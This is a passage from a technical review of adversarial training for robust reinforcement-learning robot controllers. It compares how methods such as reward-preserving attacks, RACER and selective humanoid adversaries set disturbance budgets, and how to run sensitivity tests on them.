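where $Q_\xi$ is the best return that any policy can get under that attack. For example, if the return is 10 without disturbance and 2 in the worst case, an $\alpha$ of 0.3 requires the adversary to leave at least 2 + 0.3 × 8 = 4.4 achievable. With $\alpha = 0$ the adversary has only its outer limit, and with $\alpha = 1$ it may not lower the best achievable return at all.

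The worst case assumes full-strength disturbances from that moment on. For a robot approaching the bridge, most of the possible loss comes from disturbances that would hit it on the bridge. An adversary that applies only weak disturbances on the bridge can therefore apply strong ones before the robot gets there and still stay within the limit.

The condition applies to a policy that has adapted to the attack, not to the current controller. An attack that leaves 4.4 achievable may still limit an untrained controller to 2, so the controller has something to learn.

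### When the preferred route changes

Schott and colleagues also worked out when such an adversary makes a safe action better than a risky one with a higher nominal return. If the adversary pushes the value of both actions down to the required minimum, the safe action wins when

$$Q_w(\text{safe}) - Q_w(\text{risky}) > \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\left[Q_0(\text{risky}) - Q_0(\text{safe})\right]$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, a point of return in the worst case counts as much as a point without disturbance. With $\alpha = 0.8$, the safe action scores higher only if it gains more than four points in the worst case for every point it loses without disturbance.

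In the earlier example with two routes, the short route earns 10, or 0 after a hard push, and the long route always earns 7. The long route is 7 points better in the worst case and 3 points worse without disturbance, so the robot should take it whenever $\alpha$ is below 0.7. Suppose the adversary can choose how often to push hard, but must leave the short route worth at least $10\alpha$ on average. Choosing $\alpha$ then sets how common the worst case can be. With $\alpha = 0.3$, the adversary can push hard on 70% of trips, which lowers the short route's value to 3 and makes the long route better. With $\alpha = 0.8$, it can do so on only 20% of trips, and the short route is still worth 8. The threshold of 0.7 corresponds to hard pushes on 30% of trips, the same frequency above which real pushes would justify the long route.

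The result is different if the adversary has to use the same push on every trip. A hard push would reduce the short route's value to 0, which isn't allowed when $\alpha$ is above zero, so the adversary has to push gently and the short route keeps its full value of 10. The published condition includes a correction for values that stay above the minimum, but the correction has the wrong sign, an error that first appears in the last line of the proof. With $\alpha = 0.3$, the published condition would predict a switch to the long route.

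A second result is that an outer limit that is too large gives the agent no reason to choose a safer path. If the adversary is so strong that the worst case is equally bad from every state and after every action, the rule scales all the returns in the same way and leaves their order unchanged. If the worst case were 0 on both routes, an $\alpha$ of 0.3 would preserve 3 on the short route and 2.1 on the long one, and the robot would keep to the short route, though it could learn to recover from disturbances along the way. The designer therefore still has to set an outer limit under which some paths are safer than others.

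Schott and colleagues tried the rule on the small grid where robust value iteration had avoided the path to the goal. The adversary can shift the robot's moves toward worse neighboring squares. The algorithm first calculates the returns without disturbance and in the worst case, and uses them to determine how much return must remain achievable. It then starts with the full radius at every state and action, and gradually shrinks it wherever the disturbances do too much harm. With $\alpha = 0.3$, the resulting policy reached the goal. The proof guarantees only that the algorithm converges to a locally stable solution, which may not be the best one.

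### Estimating the limit with a critic

On a simulated robot, nobody can calculate these returns exactly, so Schott and colleagues train neural networks (the "critic") to estimate them. A standard attack sets the direction of each disturbance, and the critic determines its size.

One network estimates the return if every disturbance has the same size. Its estimates for size zero and for the outer limit are the two ends of the gap. A second network estimates the return if the current disturbance has a given size and later ones follow the rule. The algorithm tries 40 sizes, starting at the outer limit and reducing the size by a quarter each time, and finds the largest one that preserves enough return.

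Suppose the outer limit is 0.3 and the required return is 4.4. If the second network predicts a return of 3.9 for a disturbance of 0.3, 4.3 for 0.225 and 4.8 for 0.169, the largest permitted size is 0.169.

The adversary draws the size of its disturbance at random from an exponential distribution that exceeds the permitted size 1% of the time, so that the networks receive data on disturbances of all sizes. The average draw is only about 22% of the permitted size, so most disturbances are much gentler than they could be. Schott and colleagues acknowledge that this sampling is more cautious and suggest lowering $\alpha$ to compensate.

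The best policy under attack is also unknown, so the networks instead estimate returns for a slowly updated copy of the controller. Where the controller is bad at the task, its return is low even without disturbance, so the adversary has to preserve very little return under the rule. Starting with a trained controller reduces this problem, and Schott and colleagues trained theirs normally for 20 million steps before the first attack.

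The neural network experiments used one robot, the half-cheetah, with three training runs per setting. They disturbed only the controller's observations and left disturbances to the dynamics for future work. When the controller was fixed, lowering $\alpha$ led to larger disturbances and lower returns, as intended. Controllers trained with $\alpha$ between 0.3 and 0.7 performed well across the range of test disturbances. Training with the best value, 0.6, also gave better overall results than training with disturbances of fixed or random size.

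The half-cheetah is not an ideal test of the bridge argument. In the standard version of this task, an episode continues even if the robot falls over, so few disturbances are fatal. A hopper or a walker would have many more states in which one push decides the episode.

### Restraining the adversary near a fall

Wu and colleagues use a simpler rule in a method called RACER. They define a risk score from quantities such as the height of the robot's torso and subtract it from the adversary's reward:

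$$r_a = -\left(r_p + R(s)\right), \qquad R(s) = \sum_i \beta_i R_i(s_i)$$

Here $r_p$ is the controller's reward, each $R_i$ measures how far one quantity has passed a threshold, and the weights $\beta_i$ adjust during training. For the walker, the risk grows as the torso drops below a height of 1.2, leans away from vertical or moves faster than 2. For the hopper and the cart-pole, large motor commands also count as risk.

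The risk weights determine whether the adversary gets more reward when the walker falls. Suppose a slow, upright walker receives a reward of 0.4 per step and has no risk, so the adversary's reward is −0.4. After a fall, the walker receives no reward, and its height and lean are 0.9 and 0.8 past their thresholds. With weights of 0.1, the adversary's reward is −0.17, so it still gains from the fall, but less than the 0.4 it would gain without the risk term. With weights of 1, its reward is −1.7, so it does better by keeping the walker upright.

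The term makes risky states undesirable for the adversary but does not penalise force, although Wu and colleagues describe it as making the adversary weaker in those states. The adversary can respond by pushing less or by pushing the robot back up. The speed threshold can even give the adversary a further incentive to slow the robot down, because the standard version of the running task rewards speeds up to 8 metres per second and a walker that runs well therefore counts as at risk.

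Wu and colleagues compared three adversaries on the running walker: one that was weaker in risky states, one that was stronger there and one that ignored risk. The adversary that was weaker in risky states led to clearly higher returns and less variation across five training runs. The one that was stronger there made training unstable and left the controller worse at the end. However, these returns were measured during training, so facing a gentler adversary could by itself have raised them.

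A test with a new adversary avoids this problem. The table gives the mean return and the spread over five runs from Wu and colleagues' test of this kind. It also includes ordinary training for reference, but those scores come from tests without an adversary.

| Method | Walker, running | Hopper, standing | Cheetah, running | Cart-pole, balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no attack | 261 ± 56 | 119 ± 160 | 275 ± 62 | 498.5 ± 0.3 |
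| RARL | 258 ± 50 | 153 ± 112 | 268 ± 52 | 497.8 ± 1.2 |
| MixedNE-LD | 233 ± 42 | 135 ± 215 | 227 ± 54 | 238.0 ± 179.9 |
| CAT | 229 ± 24 | 144 ± 71 | 193 ± 14 | 301.1 ± 21.5 |
| QARL | 254 ± 47 | 145 ± 196 | 293 ± 42 | 498.3 ± 0.6 |
| RACER | 300 ± 47 | 190 ± 191 | 310 ± 27 | 498.5 ± 0.3 |

RACER had the highest mean on all four tasks. Its lead over the next best method was 42 points on the walker, 37 on the hopper and 17 on the cheetah, in each case less than the spread of its own runs or the other method's. On the cart-pole, RARL, QARL and RACER all came close to the maximum of 500. RACER's spread on the hopper was larger than that of RARL or CAT, which contradicts the claim that its results vary less.

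Wu and colleagues did not test A2P-SAC, whose mixing weight depends on how far apart the two sides' actions are, not on whether the robot is about to fall.

### Which part of RACER helps

RACER adds two changes to QARL, and only one of them concerns the adversary. The other concerns the pair of value networks that SAC trains for each side. SAC uses the lower of their two estimates because a single network tends to be too optimistic. Wu and colleagues argue that disturbances make the two networks disagree more, so the lower estimate becomes too pessimistic. RACER therefore penalizes disagreement. If the estimates are $q_0$ and $q_1$, and $S$ is their average size, the penalty is

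$$\lambda\,\frac{(q_0 - q_1)^2}{4S}$$

apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero.

To separate the effects of the two changes, Wu and colleagues trained versions with only the risk term, only the penalty, both or neither. Removing either one lowered the return under altered physics, and removing both lowered it most. They found that the risk term mainly sped up early learning, while the penalty made training smoother. Adding both changes to RARL and to MixedNE-LD also raised returns, though they show this only for the cheetah.

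However, the penalty seems too small to matter. SAC already trains both networks toward the same target, and if their estimates differ by $g$, the ordinary training loss is at least $g^2/2$. The penalty adds $\lambda g^2/4S$, which strengthens the existing pull toward agreement by a fraction $\lambda/2S$. RACER uses $\lambda = 0.0001$. With rewards of about 0.5 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, $S$ would be around 50, and the fraction would be one in a million. Even if $S$ were only 1, it would be one in 20,000.

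Wu and colleagues also varied $\lambda$. The table gives the mean returns over five runs, with the physics altered and no adversary.

| $\lambda$ | Walker | Hopper | Cheetah | Cart-pole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (QARL) | 214 | 93 | 233 | 295 |
| 0.00001 | 239 | 67 | 232 | 294 |
| 0.0001 | 264 | 132 | 241 | 301 |
| 0.001 | 205 | 88 | 221 | 285 |
| 0.01 | 216 | 122 | 240 | 298 |

The scores go up and down without a clear trend. If the code follows the published formula, the last four rows are nearly the same method run four times, and the differences between them are mostly luck. Those differences reach 59 points in the walker's mean, more than RACER's 46-point lead over QARL in the test with a new adversary. Wu and colleagues used 0.0001, the value with the highest scores, in their main experiments.

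The table may also give a rough estimate of the risk term's effect. Wu and colleagues label the first row QARL, which has neither change. If the other four rows include the risk term, their average suggests that it adds 17 points on the walker, 9 on the hopper and almost nothing on the other two tasks. If they leave it out, the table doesn't measure its effect, and the main evidence for the term is the comparison of three adversaries on the walker.

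### Choosing when to disturb

*Keep on Going* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) takes almost the opposite approach for humanoid robots. Its adversary looks for the moments when the robot is most vulnerable and disturbs it only then. At each step $t$, the adversary sets a switch $b_t$ to 1 to disturb the robot or 0 to leave it alone. It maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \hat{R}_t\right] - \lambda \sum_t b_t$$

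where $\hat{R}_t$ is its reward for destabilizing the robot and $\lambda$ is now the price of disturbing one step.

The adversary should therefore disturb a step only if the expected gain exceeds $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is 0.1 and the expected gain is 0.02 on flat ground but 0.5 at the foot of a staircase, the adversary should act only at the staircase. A hard cap still limits the size of each disturbance. Because the penalty is the same for weak and strong disturbances, it favors brief ones at full strength, whereas a penalty on squared force favors long, gentle pushes.

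An earlier version of the paper, *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, lists what the adversary can change: the robot's sensor readings, its map of the terrain, its motor commands, the settings that turn commands into torque, and the torques themselves. The adversary earns reward when the robot falls, tilts, rotates quickly, or moves up or down quickly. The game is not zero-sum, because the adversary maximizes this reward as well as lowering the controller's.

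Zhang and colleagues argue that disturbing every step wastes most of the disturbances on stable states. They add that a controller trained this way can detect that conditions have changed and becomes defensive all the time instead of fixing its weak points. To test this, they trained walking controllers against either a selective adversary or a persistent one at four levels of disturbance. As the level rose, the controllers' rewards fell more slowly with the selective adversary. In tests without disturbance, controllers trained against the persistent adversary deteriorated faster than those trained against the selective one, and they declined more than controllers trained with domain randomization.

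The adversary's penalty for disturbing the robot also has to be moderate. In a task where the robot copies recorded human movements, raising the penalty from 0.001 to 0.1 made disturbances rarer and the controller better. Raising it further, to 10, made disturbances so rare that the controller got worse.

The adversary learned to disturb more steps on difficult terrain than on flat ground. In one example, it did not disturb the robot on flat ground, then made it fall with a few disturbances as the robot prepared to climb stairs. Controllers trained with domain randomization, which used the same kinds of disturbance with the same limits, completed 94.4% of their tasks under random disturbances and none under the selective adversary. Controllers trained against the selective adversary completed 97.4% under random disturbances and 95.7% under the selective adversary. The 95.7% is weaker evidence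 of robustness if the test used an adversary that these controllers had already faced in training.

Zhang and colleagues then tested walking on a real Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, with 50 trials per terrain.

| Terrain | Domain randomization | Selective adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 54% | 90% |
| Stairs | 47% | 84% |
| Gravel | 71% | 93% |
| Sand | 73% | 90% |
| Grass | 82% | 95% |

The average success rate rose from 65% to 90%. In a separate test on a two-minute dance, the controller trained with domain randomization lost its balance after 65 seconds, while the one trained against the selective adversary finished, with 32% lower tracking error. Zhang and colleagues did not test a controller trained against a persistent adversary on the real robot, so these hardware results are stronger evidence for training against a learned adversary than for choosing when it acts.

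### Practice at recovering

RACER limits disturbances in risky states, while the selective adversary targets vulnerable ones, yet both papers report better controllers. This is partly because a robot can be vulnerable without meeting RACER's criteria for risk. A robot at the foot of a staircase may be upright but one bad step from a fall, and RACER's height and lean thresholds would treat it as safe. The selective adversary also has a reason to stop once a fall is certain, because further disturbances gain it little and each one is penalized.

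Zhang and colleagues also began with controllers that could already walk, whereas RACER's controllers started from scratch, when a strong adversary harms learning most.

In some states, the robot is off balance but could still recover. An adversary that avoids these states may leave the controller with too little practice at recovering, which is the main objection to RACER. Wu and colleagues provide some evidence for this objection in their plot of the walker's height, lean and speed at 50,000 randomly chosen training steps. Without the risk term, the walker was low, tilted and nearly motionless in many of the states, while with it, most states were in a compact region of steady running. They present this as an improvement because many of the missing states taught the controller little, but the walker might have been able to recover from some of them.

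The test with a new adversary suggests that any loss in the ability to recover was small. That adversary had no risk term and was free to exploit a controller that couldn't recover, yet RACER's mean return was at least as high as QARL's on every task. But the test measures recovery only if the adversary is strong enough to bring the robot close to falling. Starting with the robot already off balance would have measured recovery directly, but Wu and colleagues did not run such a test.

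Some exposure to excessive disturbances may help. In their work on reward-preserving attacks, Schott and colleagues used an outer limit of 0.3 to calculate the permitted size but let the random draws go up to 0.5, and they report that this worked better than stopping at 0.3. Draws above 0.3 could occur on at most 1% of steps. However, these disturbances were false observations on a half-cheetah, and the result may not carry over to pushes on a robot that can fall.

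The humanoid results are the strongest evidence against always weakening the adversary in difficult places. A staircase, like a bridge, is a difficult place that the robot has to cross, and the adversary concentrated its disturbances there. The controllers still learned to cope, and on real stairs they succeeded almost twice as often as those trained with domain randomization. The disturbances must therefore have been capped low enough for a good policy to withstand them. With that cap, weakening the adversary on the stairs would only have removed useful practice.

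If the cap is too high for that, a designer can instead start some training episodes with the robot already tilted or stumbling and the adversary switched off. The controller then practices recovering from states that the adversary would otherwise avoid, without a push that makes recovery impossible.

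## How much the final policy depends on the budget

All of these methods require the designer to choose at least one number, such as a cap, a penalty weight or a share of the return to preserve. If a wide range of values produces much the same controller, a rough guess is enough. The designer can check this with a sensitivity test, training controllers with several budgets and comparing them.

### What a sensitivity test needs

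Suppose a designer trains one controller with a force cap of 10 newtons and another with a cap of 20, then tests both against adversaries of different strengths, with these returns:

| Cap in training | No force | 10 newtons | 20 newtons | 30 newtons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 newtons | 100 | 90 | 40 | 10 |
| 20 newtons | 80 | 78 | 75 | 50 |

At 20 newtons, the second controller, trained with the higher cap, scores 75 and the first scores 40. Testing each controller only at its own training cap would make the second look worse, with scores of 90 and 75, because it would face a harder test. Testing both only at 20 newtons would hide the 20 points that the second controller loses when nothing pushes it. A sensitivity test therefore needs a grid of several training budgets and several test budgets, with zero included in both.

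The test disturbances must also come from an adversary trained against the finished controller, because random disturbances of the same size are much milder. Nie and colleagues tested their walker controllers with several kinds of change to the motor commands. The return was 4725 with no change, 4713 with random changes and 1172 with the most harmful changes they could find. A test with random changes alone would have made the controller look almost immune.

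In *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding*, Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2023) trained new force adversaries like RARL's against each finished controller, using 10 random seeds. Their own method trains the controller against the most harmful members of a group of adversaries. Each table cell gives the normalized return with no disturbance, with random action noise, and against the new adversary.

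| Robot | Ordinary training | RARL | Group of adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.78 / 0.71 / 0.42 | 0.79 / 0.74 / 0.54 | 0.95 / 0.91 / 0.84 |
| Half-cheetah | 0.77 / 0.59 / 0.16 | 0.72 / 0.76 / 0.19 | 0.87 / 0.76 / 0.52 |
| Walker | 0.85 / 0.78 / 0.36 | 0.84 / 0.80 / 0.34 | 0.84 / 0.83 / 0.68 |

On the half-cheetah, RARL looks much more robust than ordinary training under random noise, but the two are almost equal against a new adversary. The table also includes ordinarily trained controllers under attack, which Wu and colleagues left out of their later test. These results suggest that RARL gives little protection against new adversaries on two of the three robots.

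A new adversary can be badly trained, which makes the controller look robust. To measure how much the adversary's training settings matter, *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tested six kinds of robust controller against a learned adversary called PA-AD, using 432 combinations of settings. The most harmful 5% of combinations for each controller, about 22, overlapped little with those for the others, so settings that worked well against one controller often failed against another. An adversary tuned on one controller and reused on the others would therefore bias a comparison in favor of the others.

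The grid provides a partial check on how well the test adversaries were trained. An adversary capped at 20 newtons can do everything that one capped at 10 can, so the true worst-case return can't rise as the test cap rises. If the measured return rises by more than chance would explain, the stronger adversary has not learned to use its extra force.

Tests with altered physics show whether robustness to pushes extends to errors in the simulator. In *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, Kim and Sreenath (2026) scaled a walker's mass, inertia, friction and motor torque separately from 0.5 to 1.5 times normal, in steps of 0.1. Raising friction above normal did not change the returns, so the upper half of the friction range was not a useful test. Changing one quantity at a time also misses combinations, such as a heavy robot on a slippery floor. Dong and colleagues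 varied mass and friction together.

Finally, the test needs enough training runs. In one of Wu and colleagues' experiments, QARL's hopper controllers had a mean return of 93 and a standard deviation of 131 over five seeds. As a return on this task can't be negative, a few runs must have gone well while others failed almost completely. A common rule of thumb gives the number of runs needed per setting as

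$$n \approx 16\,\frac{s^2}{d^2}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation between runs and $d$ is the difference one hopes to detect. (This gives an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level.) For a difference of 39 points on this hopper, the result is about 180 runs per setting. For a difference of 50 points on the walker, where the standard deviation was 48, it is about 15. The rule assumes roughly bell-shaped results, which the hopper's are not, but it shows how little five runs can settle.

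Testing every combination of training cap and testing cap takes many training runs. Five training caps with 10 seeds each require 50 controllers. Testing each controller at three caps, with three attempts at training the adversary at each cap, requires another 450 runs. This may be why most experiments cover only part of the grid. Lee and Lee varied the force on their pendulums, and Reddi and colleagues varied the wind in their maze, but both did so only during testing.

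### Training on one size of disturbance

Schott and colleagues came closest to a full grid, using false observations on the half-cheetah. They took a controller that could already run and continued training separate copies of it, each with observation errors of one constant size, then tested every copy on a range of sizes. Each copy was robust to errors of the size it had trained on, but this robustness did not carry over well to much smaller or much larger errors, a limit they would have missed by testing each copy only at its training size.

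One likely reason a controller struggles with errors smaller than those it trained on is that the attack always shifted the observation by exactly the chosen amount, so the controller could learn to rely on a shift of that size. It would then overcorrect when the shift was smaller, much as Vinitsky's walker leans into a wind that has stopped. A force cap, by contrast, lets the adversary push less hard than the maximum. But adversaries in zero-sum games tend to push at full strength, so controllers trained with a single force cap could have the same weakness.

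Schott and colleagues also trained copies with errors of random size, drawn uniformly between zero and a maximum. These copies were robust over a broader range, but their reward-preserving method did better still. Random sizes are easy to add to most training methods and need no schedule, but the evidence comes from a single robot.

Nie and colleagues instead trained walkers with several caps on the change to each motor command and kept the cap at 0.2 in testing. They compared these walkers' returns with those of ordinarily trained walkers under the same attack. Training caps between 0.20 and 0.25 gave the best results, with the lower end better against random changes and the higher end better against the most harmful ones.

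This balance depended on the cap and also on the weight that Nie and colleagues' method gives to return without disturbance. The remaining weight goes to return under attack. A weight of 0.6 on return without disturbance was better against weak attacks, and 0.4 was better against strong ones. The best cap found in a sweep at one fixed weight may therefore not be the best at another.

### Varying the uncertainty radius

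*Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* compares hopper controllers trained with PPO at a range of fixed radii. Those trained with small radii coped badly with noise in their actions and observations and with altered physics. Those trained with large radii were too cautious and had low returns. The researchers use this result to argue for scheduling the radius.

Their other experiments show that the same radius can have very different effects with different learning algorithms. The table gives average returns when random actions replaced 10% of the controller's own. The fixed radius was 1, and the random radius varied between 0 and 1.

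| Robot | PPO: none | PPO: fixed | PPO: random | DDPG: none | DDPG: fixed | DDPG: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 789.5 | 352.8 | 342.8 | 472.9 | 663.1 | 934.6 |
| Walker | 1048.3 | 425.8 | 473.8 | 483.4 | 483.2 | 565.7 |
| Half-cheetah | 1168.0 | 1158.1 | 1243.1 | 5916.9 | 6198.7 | 5937.8 |
| Humanoid | 588.0 | 499.8 | 542.1 | 929.2 | 1381.2 | 912.9 |

With PPO, a fixed radius of 1 cut the return by more than half on the hopper and the walker. With DDPG, it made no difference on the walker and raised the return by 40% on the hopper. The fixed radius lowered the return in all 15 hopper tests with PPO and raised it in 14 of them with DDPG. These tests also covered false observations and altered physics. In the table, the PPO losses on the hopper and the walker are clearer than the DDPG gains, because the 95% intervals for DDPG with and without the radius overlap.

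The robot and the nominal physics were the same with both algorithms, so whether the task was possible at a radius of 1 can't have depended on the choice between PPO and DDPG. The low PPO returns therefore look more like failed training than a necessary consequence of making the policy robust. A designer who finds the best radius with one algorithm would have to repeat the search after switching to another.

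Random radii did not reliably improve on the fixed radius here, beating it on three of the four robots with PPO and two of the four with DDPG. A random radius changed only how pessimistic the estimates of future return were, so it added no variety to the controller's practice. In Schott and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, a random size changed the disturbances that the controller practised against.

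### A sweep that levels off

Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2026), in *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation*, published the most complete table of returns against training radius. Their test is a small game in which four agents each choose a safe or a risky action. If a fraction $\rho$ of them choose the risky one, the team falls into a trap with probability

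$$p = (0.6 + \sigma)\,\rho$$

where $\sigma$ is the shift in the physics, zero in the nominal model. If the team avoids the trap, its reward is higher on average the more agents took the risk. When all four take it, the chance of the trap is 60% with no shift and 100% with a shift of 0.4. When all four play safe, there is no chance of the trap whatever the shift.

In training, the radius limits how much probability the adversary can move from some outcomes to others (the total variation distance). With a radius of 0.1, it can move 10 percentage points from the best outcome to the worst. The algorithm calculates the adversary's effect on the expected return without using a second policy. The table gives mean returns and standard deviations from three seeds with 50 test episodes each.

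| Training radius | Return with no shift | Return with a shift of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.366 ± 0.444 | 0.037 ± 0.105 |
| 0.1 | 0.349 ± 0.236 | 0.214 ± 0.160 |
| 0.2 | 0.338 ± 0.139 | 0.254 ± 0.142 |
| 0.3 | 0.336 ± 0.112 | 0.262 ± 0.137 |
| 0.4 | 0.334 ± 0.119 | 0.257 ± 0.140 |
| 0.5 | 0.336 ± 0.122 | 0.259 ± 0.138 |

A radius of 0.1, a quarter of the test shift, produced almost four-fifths of the largest gain. Returns barely changed from 0.2 upwards, and Ghosh and colleagues warn against ranking the larger radii on such small differences.

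The large standard deviations probably come more from luck within episodes than from differences between training runs. A team that always takes the risk falls into the trap 60% of the time. If its mean return is 0.366, it must earn about 0.915 in the other 40% of episodes. This variation alone gives a standard deviation of 0.448, almost exactly the value in the first row. Over 150 episodes, the resulting standard error of the mean is 0.036, which is larger than the apparent loss of 0.03 in nominal return.

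A larger experiment by the same researchers, with 200 episodes per seed, gives a clearer estimate of how much return robust training loses. Without robust training, the return was 0.392 with no shift and 0.063 with a shift of 0.4. With a training radius of 0.3, the returns were 0.338 and 0.277. The robust agents were ahead once the shift exceeded about 0.1. If agents will meet either no shift or a shift of 0.4, robust training loses 0.054 in the first case and gains 0.214 in the second. It therefore raises the expected return when the large shift occurs more than 0.054 / 0.268, or about 20%, of the time.

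### Learned adversaries

Few studies vary the limit on the force that a learned adversary may use. The clearest example is still a 2022 experiment by Zhai and colleagues, in which high caps clearly harmed RARL's controllers only on the two pendulums. Since then, nobody seems to have published a full grid of experiments with several force caps in both training and testing and a new adversary for each controller.

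In 2019, Tessler and colleagues chose a mixing weight of 0.1 after a sweep on the hopper, and it mostly worked on their other robots too. Nie and colleagues later got much worse results from the same two methods, blending and takeover. They report the better of the two scores in each test, which favors the methods.

| Robot | Ordinary training, no disturbance | Tessler's methods, no disturbance | Ordinary training, worst attack | Tessler's methods, worst attack |
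|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3155 | 2865 | 621 | 806 |
| Walker | 3953 | 2616 | 740 | 1070 |
| Half-cheetah | 9745 | 1461 | 2941 | 676 |
| Ant | 5548 | 705 | 719 | 56 |

Tessler and colleagues had tuned the mixing weight on the hopper, where the methods reduced the nominal return by 9% and improved the return under the worst attack. On the half-cheetah and the ant, the methods reduced the nominal return by more than 80%, and the controllers also performed worse under attack. The adversary may have been too strong for these two robots, or the methods may have trained badly for other reasons. Sweeping the mixing weight on each robot could distinguish between these explanations.

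Two 2025 studies vary the strength of the training attack without varying a force. *Keep on Going* does this with four levels of disturbance for humanoids. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) changes how many members of a team the adversary can attack. The attack starts with one agent and then spreads to a set number of others. In a battle scenario called 8m, training with three follow-up targets produced the most robust team, and learning deteriorated with four. In a second scenario, MMM, four was best.

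The 8m result is partly circular. The researchers tested every team against the default attack, and they had chosen its budget of three because that value did best in this sweep. Three may be a good training budget in general, or it may have done best because it matched the test budget.

### Whether to train at the expected disturbance

For a perfect learner, matching the budgets would always be the best choice. Let $J_t(\pi)$ be the worst-case return of policy $\pi$ against adversaries with budget $t$, and let $\pi_b$ be the policy with the best worst case at budget $b$. Then by definition

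$$J_t(\pi_t) \ge J_t(\pi_b)$$

for every $b$. When the test is a worst-case test at budget $t$, no other training budget can do better than $t$, although some may do equally well.

In real experiments, the best training budget can be below or above the test budget. Random disturbances do less harm than adversarial ones of the same size, so a smaller training budget is often enough when the disturbances in use are random. This fits Nie and colleagues' finding that the lower caps did better against random changes. If the training adversary is poor at finding harmful disturbances, a budget somewhat above the test budget may compensate, which could explain why the higher caps did better against the worst attacks. If a strong adversary disrupts learning, the best budget may be well below the expected disturbance, as the hopper results with PPO suggest.

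The sweeps are broadly compatible with a curve that rises, levels off and then falls as the training budget grows, but none clearly shows all three parts. In Ghosh and colleagues' sweep, returns rise and level off, with no fall up to a radius of 0.5. Zhai's results fall at high caps for the pendulum but stay almost flat at all caps for the half-cheetah. The budget at which performance starts to fall, if it does, depends on the robot and the learning algorithm, so a designer can't take it from someone else's experiment.

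Theory says little about how steep the loss of nominal return should be. Kim and Sreenath show that the gap between a policy's nominal return and its worst-case return within a KL radius $\epsilon$ grows no faster than $C\sqrt{\epsilon}$, for some constant $C$. With $\pi_0$ for the policy with the best nominal return, this also limits the nominal return that a perfect learner gives up:

$$J_0(\pi_\epsilon) \ge J_\epsilon(\pi_\epsilon) \ge J_\epsilon(\pi_0) \ge J_0(\pi_0) - C\sqrt{\epsilon}$$

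The first step holds because a worst case is never better than the nominal case, the second holds because $\pi_\epsilon$ has the best worst case, and the third follows from the bound. Quadrupling the radius therefore doubles the largest possible loss.

But $C$ is very large for long tasks. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, a standard estimate of $C$ is about 7,000, while the highest possible return is 100. The bound then rules out a total loss only for radii below about 0.0002. It also does not cover the additional losses when training fails.

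### How far the results apply to forces

The plateau Ghosh and colleagues found is the result least likely to carry over to a learned force. Their agents make one decision per episode, so the harm from a disturbance can't build up over time, and the safe action protects them completely from any shift. Once the agents mostly choose that action, a larger radius changes little. A hopping robot has no action that makes it immune to pushes, and a sweep of force caps that goes high enough will eventually reach a force at which no policy can keep the robot upright.

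The bound on nominal loss doesn't apply to forces in a deterministic simulator either. Even a small force changes the next state, and no finite KL radius allows such a change when the dynamics are deterministic.

Findings on false observations apply only partly to pushes, because a controller can't protect itself from a push by reacting less to small differences in what it observes. The best perturbation size in Schott and colleagues' experiment is therefore no guide to setting a force cap. The specialization they found is more likely to apply, because it depends on the controller always facing disturbances of the same size.

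Nie and colleagues' sweep is the closest to a sweep of forces, since changing a motor command physically moves the robot. The best cap was between 0.20 and 0.25 for a test at 0.2, which supports training at or slightly above the expected disturbance. But changes to motor commands can't reproduce every outside force, and the result comes from one robot and one test strength. The method also has no second policy, so it avoids much of the instability that makes large budgets harmful in RARL.
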